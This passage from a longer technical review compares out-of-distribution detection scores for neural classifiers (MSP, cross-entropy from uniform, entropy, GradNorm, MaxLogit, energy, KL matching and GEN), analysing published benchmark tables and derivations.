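MixOE, an earlier variant of OE, trains on pixel-by-pixel averages of an ID image and an outlier, with weights w and 1 − w. The target is w + (1 − w)/K for the ID image's class and (1 − w)/K for every other class. These targets match the ideal output of Theorem 2 when the class is certain, with w in place of r. In effect, MixOE supplies examples with intermediate values of r, which ordinary outlier sets may lack.

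Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa (2025), in *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection*, blended the logits of the two images instead. They tested classifiers of birds, aircraft and butterflies on classes left out of training. On birds, at the setting they concentrate on, FPR95 was 12.8% with blended logits, compared with 3.5% with MixOE. The higher rate may arise because no blended image passes through the network. Once an outlier's logits are all equal, blending them in only multiplies the ID image's logit gaps by w, the ID image's weight in the blend.

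Adding a term that makes the logits of a blended image match the blend of the two images' logits improved detection. FPR95 on birds fell to 0.8% with blended logits and to 0.4% with MixOE, but the MixOE classifier's accuracy dropped from 84.9% to 79.6%. Blending may also be less useful for broader classes. In the *AOE* experiments, MixOE had a near-OOD FPR95 of 51.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 19.8% for OE and 48.2% without outliers.

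Other work keeps the uniform target but chooses more carefully which images receive it, because collections from the web often contain the ID classes. Suppose trucks make up a tenth of the ID data and, by accident, a tenth of the outliers. With λ = 0.5, a typical truck has r = 0.1/(0.1 + 0.05) ≈ 0.67, so even an ideal ten-class network would give a perfectly clear picture of a truck an MSP of only 0.70. A clear picture of a class absent from the outliers could still score close to 1.

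In *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) address this by sorting the unlabelled images during training. They compute LSE(z) for each image and compare it with two thresholds, set from the scores of the labelled data after a warm-up period. Images above the upper threshold join the ID data with the predicted class as their label, and those below the lower one get the uniform target. The method leaves out the rest, whereas earlier methods treated every image not selected as ID as an outlier. The sorting still relies on the network's scores, so an ID image with a low score can end up among the outliers.

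Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026) learn about outliers from a network's features instead of its softmax output. In *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, they argue that methods based on logits waste much of the information in those features. They learn one feature subspace that captures the main variation in the ID data and another for the outliers. An input's score is the difference between its reconstruction errors in the two subspaces, so the method needs neither MSP nor H(U;p).

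## Which of the two has detected better in direct comparisons?

H(U;p) has usually detected better than MSP in the few experiments that compare them directly, by margins from negligible to large. Most of this evidence comes from one appendix on networks trained with outliers and one study of text classifiers. Other experiments test similar scores, such as entropy, but they are only indirect evidence because those scores can rank inputs differently from H(U;p).

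### The 2016 footnote

Hendrycks and Gimpel made the earliest comparison, in the paper that introduced MSP. In a footnote, they report that they also tried "the KL divergence of the softmax distribution from the uniform distribution" and that its AUROCs and AUPRs were "highly correlated" with those of MSP.

They give no numbers, and a high correlation does not mean equal performance. If one detector's AUROC were five points higher than the other's on every task, the correlation would still be perfect. The two detectors must have had identical AUROCs on one of their tasks, sorting film reviews into positive and negative, because the classifier had only two classes.

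The wording also leaves the direction of the divergence unclear, although KL(p‖U) seems more likely. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016), a companion paper by Hendrycks and Gimpel, writes the divergence as KL[p‖u]. The footnote also describes the divergence as similar to entropy, which fits KL(p‖U) because it ranks inputs in the reverse order of their entropy. The footnote therefore probably compares MSP with entropy and provides little evidence about H(U;p).

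### After Outlier Exposure

Hendrycks and colleagues compared MSP with H(U;p) itself in an appendix to their Outlier Exposure (OE) paper. They computed both scores on the same fine-tuned networks, so differences in training cannot explain the results. The table gives averages over eight OOD test sets and ten runs, with OOD as the positive class.

| ID data | Classes | AUROC: MSP | AUROC: H(U;p) | FPR95: MSP | FPR95: H(U;p) | AUPR: MSP | AUPR: H(U;p) |
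|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 97.81% | 97.92% | 9.50% | 9.04% | 90.48% | 90.85% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 87.89% | 88.46% | 38.50% | 33.31% | 58.15% | 58.30% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 92.18% | 95.45% | 13.99% | 7.45% | 79.26% | 85.71% |
| Places365 | 365 | 90.57% | 92.53% | 28.21% | 19.58% | 71.04% | 74.39% |

H(U;p) did better than MSP on every measure for all four ID datasets, although the difference on CIFAR-10 is too small to matter much. The comparison leaves out the text classifiers and SVHN, where MSP already had an AUROC of 99.96% after OE.

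On Tiny ImageNet, replacing MSP with H(U;p) raised the AUROC for detecting Gaussian noise from 76.5% to 97.1%. This accounts for about 79% of the average AUROC gain on Tiny ImageNet. A second kind of artificial noise, in which every pixel value is 1 or −1, must account for part of the rest, because MSP's AUROCs on the other six test sets were already between 97.9% and 100%, and even perfect scores on them would not make up the difference. The two kinds of noise also account for at least about two thirds of the drop in FPR95. The Tiny ImageNet result is therefore mostly evidence about detecting artificial noise, and few deployed classifiers will encounter noise like this.

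The results on Places365 are better evidence for H(U;p), though Hendrycks and colleagues do not single them out. The average FPR95 was 8.6 points lower with H(U;p) than with MSP, or 69 points in total over the eight test sets. At most 23 of those points could come from the three artificial test sets, because MSP's false positive rates there added up to 23 points. None could come from emojis or house numbers, where MSP's rates were already zero. The remaining three sets, which contain textures, ImageNet objects and new categories of scene, must therefore account for at least 46 points, an average reduction of at least 15 points on real photographs.

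For CIFAR-100, the same calculation is inconclusive. FPR95 fell by a total of about 41.5 points, and MSP's rates on the three artificial sets added up to 41.3, so nearly all of the improvement could have come from those sets.

### Why did H(U;p) do better?

Hendrycks and colleagues credit H(U;p)'s advantage to both the small probabilities, which MSP ignores, and the training towards a uniform output. To separate these explanations, we would need both scores on the same networks before and after OE, but the appendix gives only the results after OE. H(U;p) should already be the better score before OE if small probabilities are informative in any classifier, while its advantage should appear or grow afterwards if OE makes them informative.

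The result on Gaussian noise fits both explanations. MSP's AUROC of 76.5% means that the network's top probability was often as high on noise as on a photograph. H(U;p) could separate noise from photographs only because the other probabilities were more even on noise. The small probabilities therefore helped to distinguish these images, but they may have done so before OE too.

Hendrycks and colleagues also say that the improvement is largest on datasets with many classes. The drop in FPR95 increases with the number of classes, from 0.5 points with 10 classes to 8.6 points with 365. The AUROC gain, however, is larger on Tiny ImageNet than on Places365, which has more classes.

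Raw gains slightly understate the improvement on CIFAR-10, where MSP left little room for it. H(U;p) closed about 5% of the gap between MSP's AUROC and 100% on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, although CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes. It closed 42% of the gap on Tiny ImageNet and 21% on Places365. The two CIFAR datasets therefore differ clearly from the other two, but the pairs also differ in training outliers and image sizes, not only in number of classes. Four datasets are too few to show which of these differences matters.

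In *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019) cite the OE paper as showing that KL(U‖p) "performs similarly" to MSP. The small gain on CIFAR-10 may explain this more modest description, which is accurate for the CIFAR-10 classifier in their own experiment. They trained the network to recognise how far an image had been rotated as well as what it showed, and combined KL(U‖p) with the loss on the rotation task. The average AUROC rose from 91.4% for an MSP baseline to 96.2%. This result doesn't show which output score is better, because the training, the output score and the rotation term all changed at once.

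The printed formula for this combined score also has a sign problem. It adds KL(U‖p), which should be high for familiar images, to the rotation loss, which should be low for them, so one of the two terms needs a minus sign.

### Ordinary text classifiers

*D2U* (Yilmaz and Toraman, 2022) compares the two scores without outlier training, on the task of detecting requests that a voice assistant does not support. Yilmaz and Toraman fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to classify requests by intent, such as playing music or booking a restaurant. For this comparison, they trained the classifiers only on supported requests.

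Yilmaz and Toraman then scored each output by its distance from uniform, using several measures, including cross-entropy. Their general formula does not fix the order of the two distributions, but the cross-entropy must be H(U;p), because H(p;U) equals log K for every input and so could not detect anything.

The table gives AUROCs for four of the scores. The last column is MSP computed after dividing the logits by a temperature of 1,000, and the bottom row is the unweighted average across the six datasets.

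| Dataset | Intents | MSP | H(U;p) | Entropy | MSP at T = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIPS | 7 | 95.45% | 96.33% | 95.70% | 96.20% |
| TOP | 16 | 74.23% | 73.24% | 74.19% | 73.23% |
| HWU64 | 46 | 79.29% | 80.32% | 80.90% | 80.46% |
| Banking | 77 | 94.92% | 97.03% | 96.66% | 96.15% |
| CLINC | 150 | 95.34% | 96.32% | 95.90% | 96.16% |
| ACID | 175 | 90.93% | 92.01% | 91.98% | 91.83% |
| Average | | 88.36% | 89.21% | 89.22% | 89.01% |

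H(U;p) had a higher AUROC than MSP on five of the six datasets, usually by about one point. On SNIPS, Banking and CLINC, it had the highest AUROC of all the scores tested, and its advantage over MSP and the other baselines was statistically significant. With the detector set to catch 90% of unsupported requests, the average false positive rate was 25.0% for H(U;p) and 28.0% for MSP. The largest relative reduction was on Banking, from 13.3% to 7.3%.

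These results show that H(U;p) can do better than MSP without outlier training. They give little evidence of a simple link between the gain and the number of classes. The gain was 0.9 points with seven intents and 1.0 with 150, and it was largest on Banking, which has 77.

However, Yilmaz and Toraman used the same collection of unsupported requests, from CLINC, for five of the six datasets, so the six are not independent tests. The sixth, TOP, has its own unsupported requests and is the only dataset where H(U;p) did worse than MSP. This is possibly because TOP's unsupported requests resemble its supported ones more closely, making the small probabilities less informative, but one dataset is not enough to establish this.

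The earlier algebra implies that MSP at a high temperature should rank confident outputs much as H(U;p) does, and the column for this score shows that the two perform alike. On TOP, their AUROCs are 73.24% and 73.23%, both about a point below ordinary MSP. On average, the high temperature gives MSP about three quarters of the gain that H(U;p) achieves.

*D2U* also allows a rough comparison along the Rényi family, whose order controls how much the small probabilities count. The Euclidean distance from uniform depends only on the sum of the squared probabilities, so it ranks outputs in the same way as the Rényi entropy of order 2. The average AUROC is 88.4% for MSP (order infinity), 88.8% for Euclidean distance (order 2) and 89.2% for Shannon entropy (order 1). H(U;p), which corresponds to the slope at order 0, also averages 89.2%. On these datasets, the scores that use more than the top probability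 do better on average, but the extra weight that H(U;p) gives to the smallest probabilities brings no average improvement over Shannon entropy.

### Entropy against MSP

More studies have compared MSP with Shannon entropy than with H(U;p), partly because researchers often treat entropy and H(U;p) as interchangeable. For example, *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (2019), a study of dialogue systems, takes KL(p‖U) from Lee and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues and lists it as an alternative to entropy, but those earlier papers trained with KL(U‖p) or its equivalent, H(U;p). The study also states that they used the divergence only in training and MSP at test time, which overlooks the appendix on H(U;p).

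In *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Macêdo, Ren and colleagues (2019) compared entropy with MSP on ordinary image classifiers. They trained a DenseNet and a ResNet on each of three datasets and tested each trained network on three sets of OOD images. Entropy had a higher AUROC than MSP in 15 of the 18 cases, the same in one and a lower one in two. All three exceptions involved the ResNet trained on SVHN. Entropy had a higher true negative rate at a 95% true positive rate in all 18 cases.

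They also tested a different training loss, IsoMax, in which the logit for each class is the negative distance between an image's features and a learned prototype of that class. IsoMax multiplies the logits by ten during training. Omitting this factor at test time makes the outputs almost uniform. The table gives average AUROCs over both networks and their three OOD datasets.

| ID data | Ordinary loss: MSP | Ordinary loss: entropy | IsoMax: MSP | IsoMax: entropy |
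|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 92.7% | 92.9% | 98.3% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.5% | 91.9% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.6% | 77.4% | 88.5% | 91.1% |

With the ordinary loss, the gain from entropy was 0.2 points on SVHN, 0.4 on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 on CIFAR-100. As in the OE appendix, the gain was larger on the dataset with more classes. But the CIFAR-100 networks classified only about 77% of their test images correctly, compared with 95% or more for the others, so more of those images were probably ambiguous to them. Ambiguity between two classes hurts MSP more than entropy, so it could explain the larger gain just as well as the number of classes does.

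The IsoMax results come closer to a test of H(U;p), because entropy and H(U;p) should rank inputs similarly when outputs are almost uniform, as they are at a high temperature. Entropy beat MSP in all 18 cases with IsoMax, by an average of 2.6 points on CIFAR-100. This suggests that H(U;p) would also beat MSP on these networks, although Macêdo and colleagues did not test it. Using IsoMax improved detection much more than changing the score did.

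Recent work still tests entropy instead of H(U;p). *COOkeD* (2025), which combines the predictions of several classifiers, considers MSP and entropy as scores. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* tests MSP alongside Shannon entropy, Rényi entropy and collision entropy (Rényi entropy of order 2). None of these scores is equivalent to H(U;p) for classifiers with more than two classes.

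There is very little direct evidence for H(U;p) itself on ordinary image classifiers. The best-known experiment to include it tested it only as a baseline for a different score, GradNorm.

### GradNorm: multiplying by the strength of the features

GradNorm is a post-hoc score that Huang and colleagues derived from KL(U‖p). They take the gradient of this divergence with respect to the last layer's weights and use the sum of the absolute values of its entries as the score, rather than the divergence itself. A large gradient means that making the output more uniform would require strong changes to the weights. They expected large gradients to be typical of ID inputs.

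The score is simpler than it sounds, because it factorises. Let h be the list of features that enters the last layer, and let W_ik be the weight that connects feature i to class k. The logit z_k is the sum of the products h_i W_ik plus a constant, so its derivative with respect to W_ik is h_i. The derivative of KL(U‖p) with respect to z_k is p_k − 1/K, the same as for H(U;p). By the chain rule,

∂KL(U‖p)/∂W_ik = h_i (p_k − 1/K)

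Adding up the absolute values over all features and classes gives

GradNorm(x) = (Σ_i |h_i|) × (Σ_k |p_k − 1/K|)

Suppose the features are (2, 0, 1) and the output is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The first factor is 3 and the second is 0.367 + 0.133 + 0.233 = 0.733, so the score is 2.2. Both factors are available after an ordinary prediction, so computing the score requires no backward pass.

The feature factor measures how strongly the features are present, and the output factor is the L1 distance between the output and the uniform distribution. With K classes, this distance is 0 for a uniform output and just under 2(1 − 1/K) when one class has nearly all the probability. Papadopoulos and colleagues used the same distance as a training loss on outliers.

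The output factor behaves partly like MSP and partly like H(U;p). It equals twice the total amount by which probabilities exceed 1/K, because the probabilities sum to one. If only the top class exceeds 1/K, the factor is 2(MSP − 1/K), so it ranks such outputs exactly as MSP does. If several classes exceed 1/K, the factor includes the excess from each. For the earlier outputs A = (0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10) and B = (0.60, 0.398, 0.001, 0.001), the factor is 0.900 and 0.996, so it ranks B as more in-distribution, as H(U;p) does. But reducing one of B's smallest probabilities from 0.001 to 0.00001 changes the factor by at most 0.002, so it is far less sensitive than H(U;p) to noise in tiny probabilities.

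Huang and colleagues tested the score on a ResNet classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The OOD images came from iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (scenes), and Textures. The table gives averages over these four datasets, with ID as the positive class.

| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.96% | 79.29% |
| Feature factor alone | 71.00% | 74.65% |
| Output factor alone | 73.18% | 81.66% |
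| Both factors (GradNorm) | 54.70% | 86.31% |

The output factor alone improved on MSP by 3.8 points of FPR95 and 2.4 points of AUROC. This is evidence that the rest of the output contains information that MSP ignores, but it doesn't support H(U;p) in particular, because the L1 distance treats small probabilities so differently from H(U;p). Most of the full score's improvement came from combining the output with the strength of the features.

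Huang and colleagues also used KL(U‖p) directly as the score and found that GradNorm performed significantly better. They show the results in a chart but give no figures in the text. Because the comparison is with GradNorm, we can't infer from it whether KL(U‖p) is better or worse than MSP.

*Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) obtains a related decomposition without gradients. It derives two score functions from KL(U‖p), one that depends only on the input and one that depends on both the input and the class. Their combination exceeds the divergence by less than log K. The gap between the top logit and the mean logit satisfies almost the same bounds, and if the last layer has no bias terms, this gap grows in proportion to the size of the features. H(U;p) therefore partly reflects feature size, but GradNorm gives feature size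 a separate and usually larger role.

### What the ablations do and don't establish

In another ablation, Huang and colleagues replaced the uniform target with the predicted class and used the negative of the gradient norm as the score. This version's FPR95 on SUN was about 48 points worse than GradNorm's. They conclude that using information from all the classes is important.

The factorisation suggests a different explanation. With the predicted class as the target, the derivatives with respect to the logits have absolute values that sum to 2(1 − MSP), so the score is

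−2 (Σ_i |h_i|) (1 − MSP)

Familiar images tend to have a high MSP, which raises this score, but they also tend to have strong features, which lower it. The experiment is therefore not a fair test of whether MSP contains enough information about the output.

The results for different norms are similarly hard to interpret. The average FPR95 was 54.70% with the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values), 76.83% with L2 (the square root of the sum of squares) and 83.56% with L∞ (the largest absolute value). With each norm, the score splits into a feature factor and an output factor, and switching to L∞ changes both. The output factor becomes MSP − 1/K for nearly every output, and the feature factor becomes the size of the largest feature. Either change could explain the poor result.

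The effect of temperature fits the factorisation well. GradNorm worked best at T = 1. At T = 0.0625, its average FPR95 was 70.95%, almost the same as the 71.00% for the feature factor alone. At such a low temperature, the softmax gives nearly all the probability to one class for most images, so the output factor is almost constant.

GradNorm's advantage over MSP also varied with the test data and the network. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, GradNorm's average FPR95 was 28.39%, compared with 60.53% for MSP, but its AUROC on photographs of scenes was slightly lower than MSP's (85.20% and 85.99%). The gap on scenes was wider on a CIFAR-100 classifier, where GradNorm's AUROC was 65.99% and MSP's was 69.05%. Among five ImageNet networks of different sizes, GradNorm's FPR95 was 55.84% on one of the smaller ones and 66.20% on the largest.

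### Are the gradients necessary?

In *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) argue that GradNorm works because it combines information from the features and the output, and that gradients are just a roundabout way to obtain this information. They point out that GradNorm's output factor is twice the total variation distance, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, between the output and the uniform distribution.

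To test this, they tried other output scores, with and without the feature factor, on the same ImageNet benchmark and on a smaller one with six pairs of ID and OOD datasets drawn from MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. The table gives average AUROCs. The energy score here is LSE(z).

| Output score | Small benchmark: alone | Small benchmark: times feature factor | ImageNet: alone | ImageNet: times feature factor |
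|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 93.2% | 91.3% | 79.2% | 82.1% |
| Total variation | 93.5% | 90.6% (GradNorm) | 81.6% | 86.4% (GradNorm) |
| Energy | 91.0% | 89.6% | 82.7% | 87.9% |

On ImageNet, Igoe and colleagues multiplied the energy score by the feature factor and got a better detector than GradNorm on all four OOD datasets, without using the gradient of any divergence. This is strong evidence for their argument. Changing how this factor measures feature size raised the average AUROC further, to 91.7%, but they chose that setting on the test data and acknowledge that the comparison is not exactly fair.

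The table also contains a fairer test than the ablation with the predicted class. On ImageNet, total variation beat MSP by 4.3 points when both used the same feature factor and the same sign, and by 2.4 points without the feature factor. An output score that counts several likely classes therefore seems to help when there are 1,000 classes, many of them similar.

On the small benchmark, total variation was only 0.3 points better than MSP, and the feature factor usually made detection worse. For an SVHN classifier tested on MNIST digits, the factor lowered the AUROC of total variation from 81.1% to 73.5%, but for a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on SVHN, it raised the AUROC from 94.8% to 99.5%. Feature strength helps detection only when OOD inputs have weaker features, and an unfamiliar image can sometimes produce strong ones.

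## How do they compare with other scores from the same classifier?

None of the large benchmarks has tested H(U;p), but they have compared MSP with other scores that need only the classifier's logits or probabilities. The four main ones are MaxLogit and the energy score, which use the logits, and KL matching and GEN, which use the probabilities. On many networks the energy score ranks inputs almost exactly as H(U;p) does, so its results are indirect evidence about H(U;p).

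### MaxLogit and the energy score

MaxLogit is the largest logit, max z, and the energy score is LSE(z). Both depend on the overall level of the logits, which the softmax cancels. The two are closely related, because

LSE(z) = max z − log MSP

Among inputs with the same top logit, the energy score is therefore higher for those with a lower MSP.

*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed MaxLogit, which uses the largest logit as the score, for classifiers with hundreds of classes. When many classes look alike, familiar images often have a low MSP, but their largest logit can stay high. MaxLogit gives 9 for the invented dog image with logits (9, 8, 0, 0) and 3 for the unfamiliar image with logits (3, 0, 0, 0), so it correctly ranks the dog image higher, while MSP ranks the unfamiliar image higher.

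"Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings" tests MaxLogit on ResNet-50 classifiers for ImageNet and for the scenes of Places365. The table gives AUROCs on real photographs. The last column is for KL matching, another score from the same paper.

| ID data | OOD data | MSP | MaxLogit | KL matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Textures | 80% | 87% | 85% |
| ImageNet | LSUN (scenes) | 75% | 77% | 79% |
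| ImageNet | Places365 | 79% | 83% | 79% |
| Places365 | Textures | 65% | 79% | 79% |
| Places365 | Places69 (new scene categories) | 61% | 64% | 65% |

For a classifier trained on Places365, MaxLogit's average AUROC was 85.8%, compared with 76.0% for MSP. MaxLogit beat MSP on every OOD set, but about half of the average gain came from artificial blobs, and the gap was only three points on Places69, the OOD set most similar to the training data. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are easy to tell apart, MaxLogit averaged 90.22% and MSP averaged 90.08%.

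MaxLogit also works when an image can have several labels, where a softmax over the classes makes no sense. On the multi-label dataset MS-COCO, MaxLogit had an AUROC of 90.3%, and applying a softmax to the logits to use MSP gave an AUROC 19.6 points lower. H(U;p) also needs a softmax, so it has the same limitation.

In street scenes, where the classifier labels every pixel, MSP had an AUROC of 87.7% on both simulated and real images, while MaxLogit reached 89.3% on the simulated images and 92.6% on the real ones. MSP tends to flag the borders between familiar objects because the classifier splits its probability between classes there. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues suggest that the top logit can stay the same across a border as the predicted class changes.

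### Does the softmax discard useful information?

Liu and colleagues argue that softmax confidence is unsuitable for OOD detection. Log MSP equals max z − LSE(z), where z is the vector of logits and LSE is the log-sum-exp function. In-distribution inputs tend to have a higher max z, which raises log MSP, but they also tend to have a higher LSE(z), which lowers it. The subtraction therefore cancels part of the difference between in-distribution and OOD inputs that LSE(z) alone would show. Liu and colleagues also interpret LSE(z) as the log of the input's probability density, up to a constant.

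The density interpretation is hard to defend for an ordinary classifier. If we add any function c(x) to every logit, the predictions and the classification loss stay the same, but the energy score changes by c(x). The loss alone therefore cannot make the energy score match the density.

Their other theoretical argument is that training pushes LSE(z) up on the training data. We can check this by taking a small gradient step of size η on the logits. If y is the correct class, LSE(z) changes, to first order, by

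η (p_y − Σ p_k²)

This is never negative when the classifier's prediction is correct, because Σ p_k² cannot exceed the largest probability. It can be negative when the prediction is wrong. For example, if p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the third class is correct, LSE(z) falls by 0.18η. The argument holds for training images that the classifier already gets right, usually most of them by the end of training. It doesn't establish how LSE(z) changes on OOD inputs.

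The experimental evidence is stronger, though uneven. The table shows averages over six OOD datasets for wide residual networks, with in-distribution (ID) examples as the positive class.

| ID data | FPR95: MSP | FPR95: energy | AUROC: MSP | AUROC: energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.0% | 33.0% | 90.9% | 91.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.4% | 73.6% | 75.5% | 79.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the energy score greatly reduced false positives at one threshold but raised AUROC, which covers all thresholds, by only a point. Its AUROC was lower than MSP's on two datasets, textures (85.2% against 88.5%) and SVHN house numbers (91.0% against 91.9%). Liu and colleagues nevertheless use an SVHN image to illustrate energy's advantage.

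### Why the energy score is often almost the same as H(U;p)

H(U;p) equals LSE(z) − mean z, which is the energy score minus the mean logit. The two scores would be equivalent if the mean logit were the same for every input, and a common way of training makes it very nearly the same.

The derivative of the classification loss with respect to z_k is p_k, minus 1 if k is the correct class. These derivatives sum to zero over the classes, and so do the gradients for the last-layer weight vectors w_k, which are the same derivatives multiplied by the features h. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on this loss therefore never changes the average of the K weight vectors. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, moves this average towards zero. The mean logit is the dot product of the average weight vector and the features, plus a constant, so after training it depends very little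 on the input.

Zhang and colleagues trained their CIFAR classifiers for OpenOOD v1.5 with SGD for 100 epochs, with a momentum of 0.9, a weight decay of 0.0005 and a learning rate that fell from 0.1 along a cosine curve. With batches of 128 images, these settings shrink the average weight vector by a factor of more than 10,000, so the energy score and H(U;p) should have almost identical AUROCs on such a network.

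Liu and colleagues' argument has a different implication when the mean logit is constant. The softmax then loses no information that could affect a ranking, because subtracting the average log-probability from each log-probability recovers the logits up to that constant. MSP still loses information, but only because it uses only the largest probability. H(U;p) uses all the probabilities, so it has the benefit of the energy score without access to the overall level of the logits.

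The near-equivalence still holds after training with Outlier Exposure, because the derivatives of H(U;p) with respect to the logits, p_k − 1/K, also sum to zero. It can fail for networks trained with the Adam optimiser, which rescales each weight's gradient separately, or with an energy loss, which moves all the logits up or down together.

### KL matching

MSP, H(U;p) and Shannon entropy do not depend on which class has which probability. If we shuffle the probabilities among the classes, all three scores stay the same. KL matching, which Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues introduced alongside MaxLogit, does take account of the classes. It replaces the uniform distribution with a typical output for each class. The template d_k is the average softmax output over held-out ID inputs that the classifier assigns to class k, so building it requires no labels. The score is

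−min_k KL(p‖d_k)

The template-based score is high when the classifier's output is close to at least one template, whereas H(U;p) is high when the output is far from uniform.

Suppose a classifier has the classes husky, malamute and tabby cat, with templates (0.6, 0.35, 0.05), (0.35, 0.6, 0.05) and (0.02, 0.02, 0.96). An output of (0.6, 0.35, 0.05) matches the husky template exactly and gets the maximum score of 0. An output of (0.6, 0.05, 0.35) gets −0.58 because a mixture of husky and cat is unusual. MSP and H(U;p) are each the same for both outputs, since the outputs contain the same three numbers.

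KL matching can also give a familiar image a low score because its top probability is higher than the template's. An unusually clear picture of a husky, with an output of (0.998, 0.001, 0.001), gets −0.50, almost as low as the strange mixture. This may be one reason KL matching does badly on CIFAR-10, where many familiar images have an MSP very close to 1.

KL matching also needs held-out ID data and K templates of K numbers each. *Predicted Embedding Power Regression for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) points out that the computation needed to score an image therefore grows with the square of the number of classes. This is manageable for 1,000 classes but not for tens of thousands.

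### GEN, a close relative of H(U;p)

Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, start from a family of generalised entropies,

G_γ(p) = Σ p_k^γ (1 − p_k)^γ

with γ between 0 and 1, and use −G_γ(p) as the score. They show that the negative of any smooth, concave function that treats all classes alike is a measure of distance from the uniform distribution, apart from a constant. H(U;p) fits this description as well. If we take Σ log p_k as the generalised entropy, their distance is exactly K·KL(U‖p).

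A small γ makes the score sensitive to small departures from a fully confident output. It also brings GEN close to H(U;p). For small γ, x^γ is approximately 1 + γ log x. Applying this to each term of the sum over all K classes gives

−G_γ(p) ≈ −K + γ [K·H(U;p) − Σ log(1 − p_k)]

Neither −K nor the factor γ affects the ranking, so as γ approaches 0 the ranking by GEN approaches the ranking by

K·H(U;p) − Σ log(1 − p_k)

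The second term is never negative and is large only when one class has nearly all the probability. For a ten-class output with an MSP of 0.99 and the rest spread evenly, K·H(U;p) is 61.2 and the second term is 4.6. For the earlier outputs A = (0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10) and B = (0.60, 0.398, 0.001, 0.001), the two terms sum to 8.8 and 16.7, so this limit ranks B as more in-distribution, as H(U;p) does.

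Liu, Lochman and Zach use γ = 0.1 on ImageNet, which is too large for the approximation to be accurate when probabilities are tiny. Lowering a probability from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ reduces p^0.1 by 0.185, and lowering it further to 10⁻⁷ reduces it by only 0.117, whereas both steps add the same amount to H(U;p). GEN with γ = 0.1 is therefore less sensitive than H(U;p) to noise in the smallest probabilities.

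They reduce this noise further by summing over only the M most likely classes, with M = 100 for ImageNet's 1,000. They argue that small random variations in hundreds of tiny probabilities can otherwise change the ranking. The truncation has a minor theoretical drawback, because the score is no longer lowest for a uniform output. An output spread evenly over all 1,000 classes gets −50.1, but one spread evenly over 100 classes gets −63.0 and so counts as more anomalous.

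The supplement to *GEN* (2023) compares the scores on six ImageNet classifiers. The table gives AUROCs averaged over four OOD datasets: OpenImage-O, Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-O, a set of natural images chosen because they fool classifiers.

| Classifier | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy | Entropy | GEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | 77.0% | 78.4% | 77.4% | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| DeiT | 79.4% | 76.8% | 72.8% | 80.6% | 84.6% |
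| RepVGG | 78.0% | 77.5% | 76.3% | 79.0% | 81.3% |
| ResNet-50-D | 78.0% | 75.5% | 71.3% | 78.8% | 82.8% |
| Swin | 87.6% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 89.6% | 91.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 89.3% | 94.6% | 94.9% | 91.9% | 94.3% |
| Average | 81.6% | 81.9% | 80.1% | 83.1% | 85.7% |

GEN and entropy beat MSP on every network. The energy score was the least dependable, ranging from 5.6 points better than MSP on ViT-B/16 to 6.7 points worse on ResNet-50-D. GEN's lead over MSP was much smaller on two further datasets of scenes, SUN and Places, where GEN averaged 83.9% and MSP 83.1%.

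These experiments did not include H(U;p), and GEN's success doesn't mean that H(U;p) would also do well. Increasing M made GEN worse on most of the networks, though not on ViT-B/16, and including more logits in the energy score had the same effect. H(U;p) uses all the classes, so it may have the same problem. A variant could average −log p_k over only the most likely classes, but it would require choosing M and would behave like the truncated score on uniform outputs.

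### OpenOOD: small differences on near-OOD data, larger ones on far-OOD

OpenOOD v1.5 is the broadest comparison, with nearly 40 methods and four ID datasets. Zhang and colleagues applied the post-hoc scores to the same ordinary classifiers, using a ResNet-18 for each of the three smaller datasets and a pretrained ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They averaged the ResNet-18 results over three training runs and tuned settings on validation images separate from the test data. The table gives AUROCs. "Scaled MSP" is MSP after temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant chosen to calibrate the classifier.

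| ID data | OOD data | MSP | Scaled MSP | Energy | KL matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.0% | 88.1% | 87.6% | 79.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.3% | 80.9% | 80.9% | 76.6% |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 83.3% | 83.7% | 82.5% | 80.8% |
| ImageNet | Near | 76.0% | 77.1% | 75.9% | 76.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.7% | 91.0% | 91.2% | 82.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.8% | 78.7% | 79.8% | 76.2% |
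| ImageNet-200 | Far | 90.1% | 90.8% | 90.9% | 88.5% |
| ImageNet | Far | 85.2% | 87.6% | 89.5% | 87.6% |

The energy score did better than MSP on all four far-OOD sets, by up to 4.2 points, but slightly worse on three of the four near-OOD sets. MaxLogit was within 0.6 points of the energy score on near-OOD data. The differences on CIFAR-10 were smaller than the variation between training runs.

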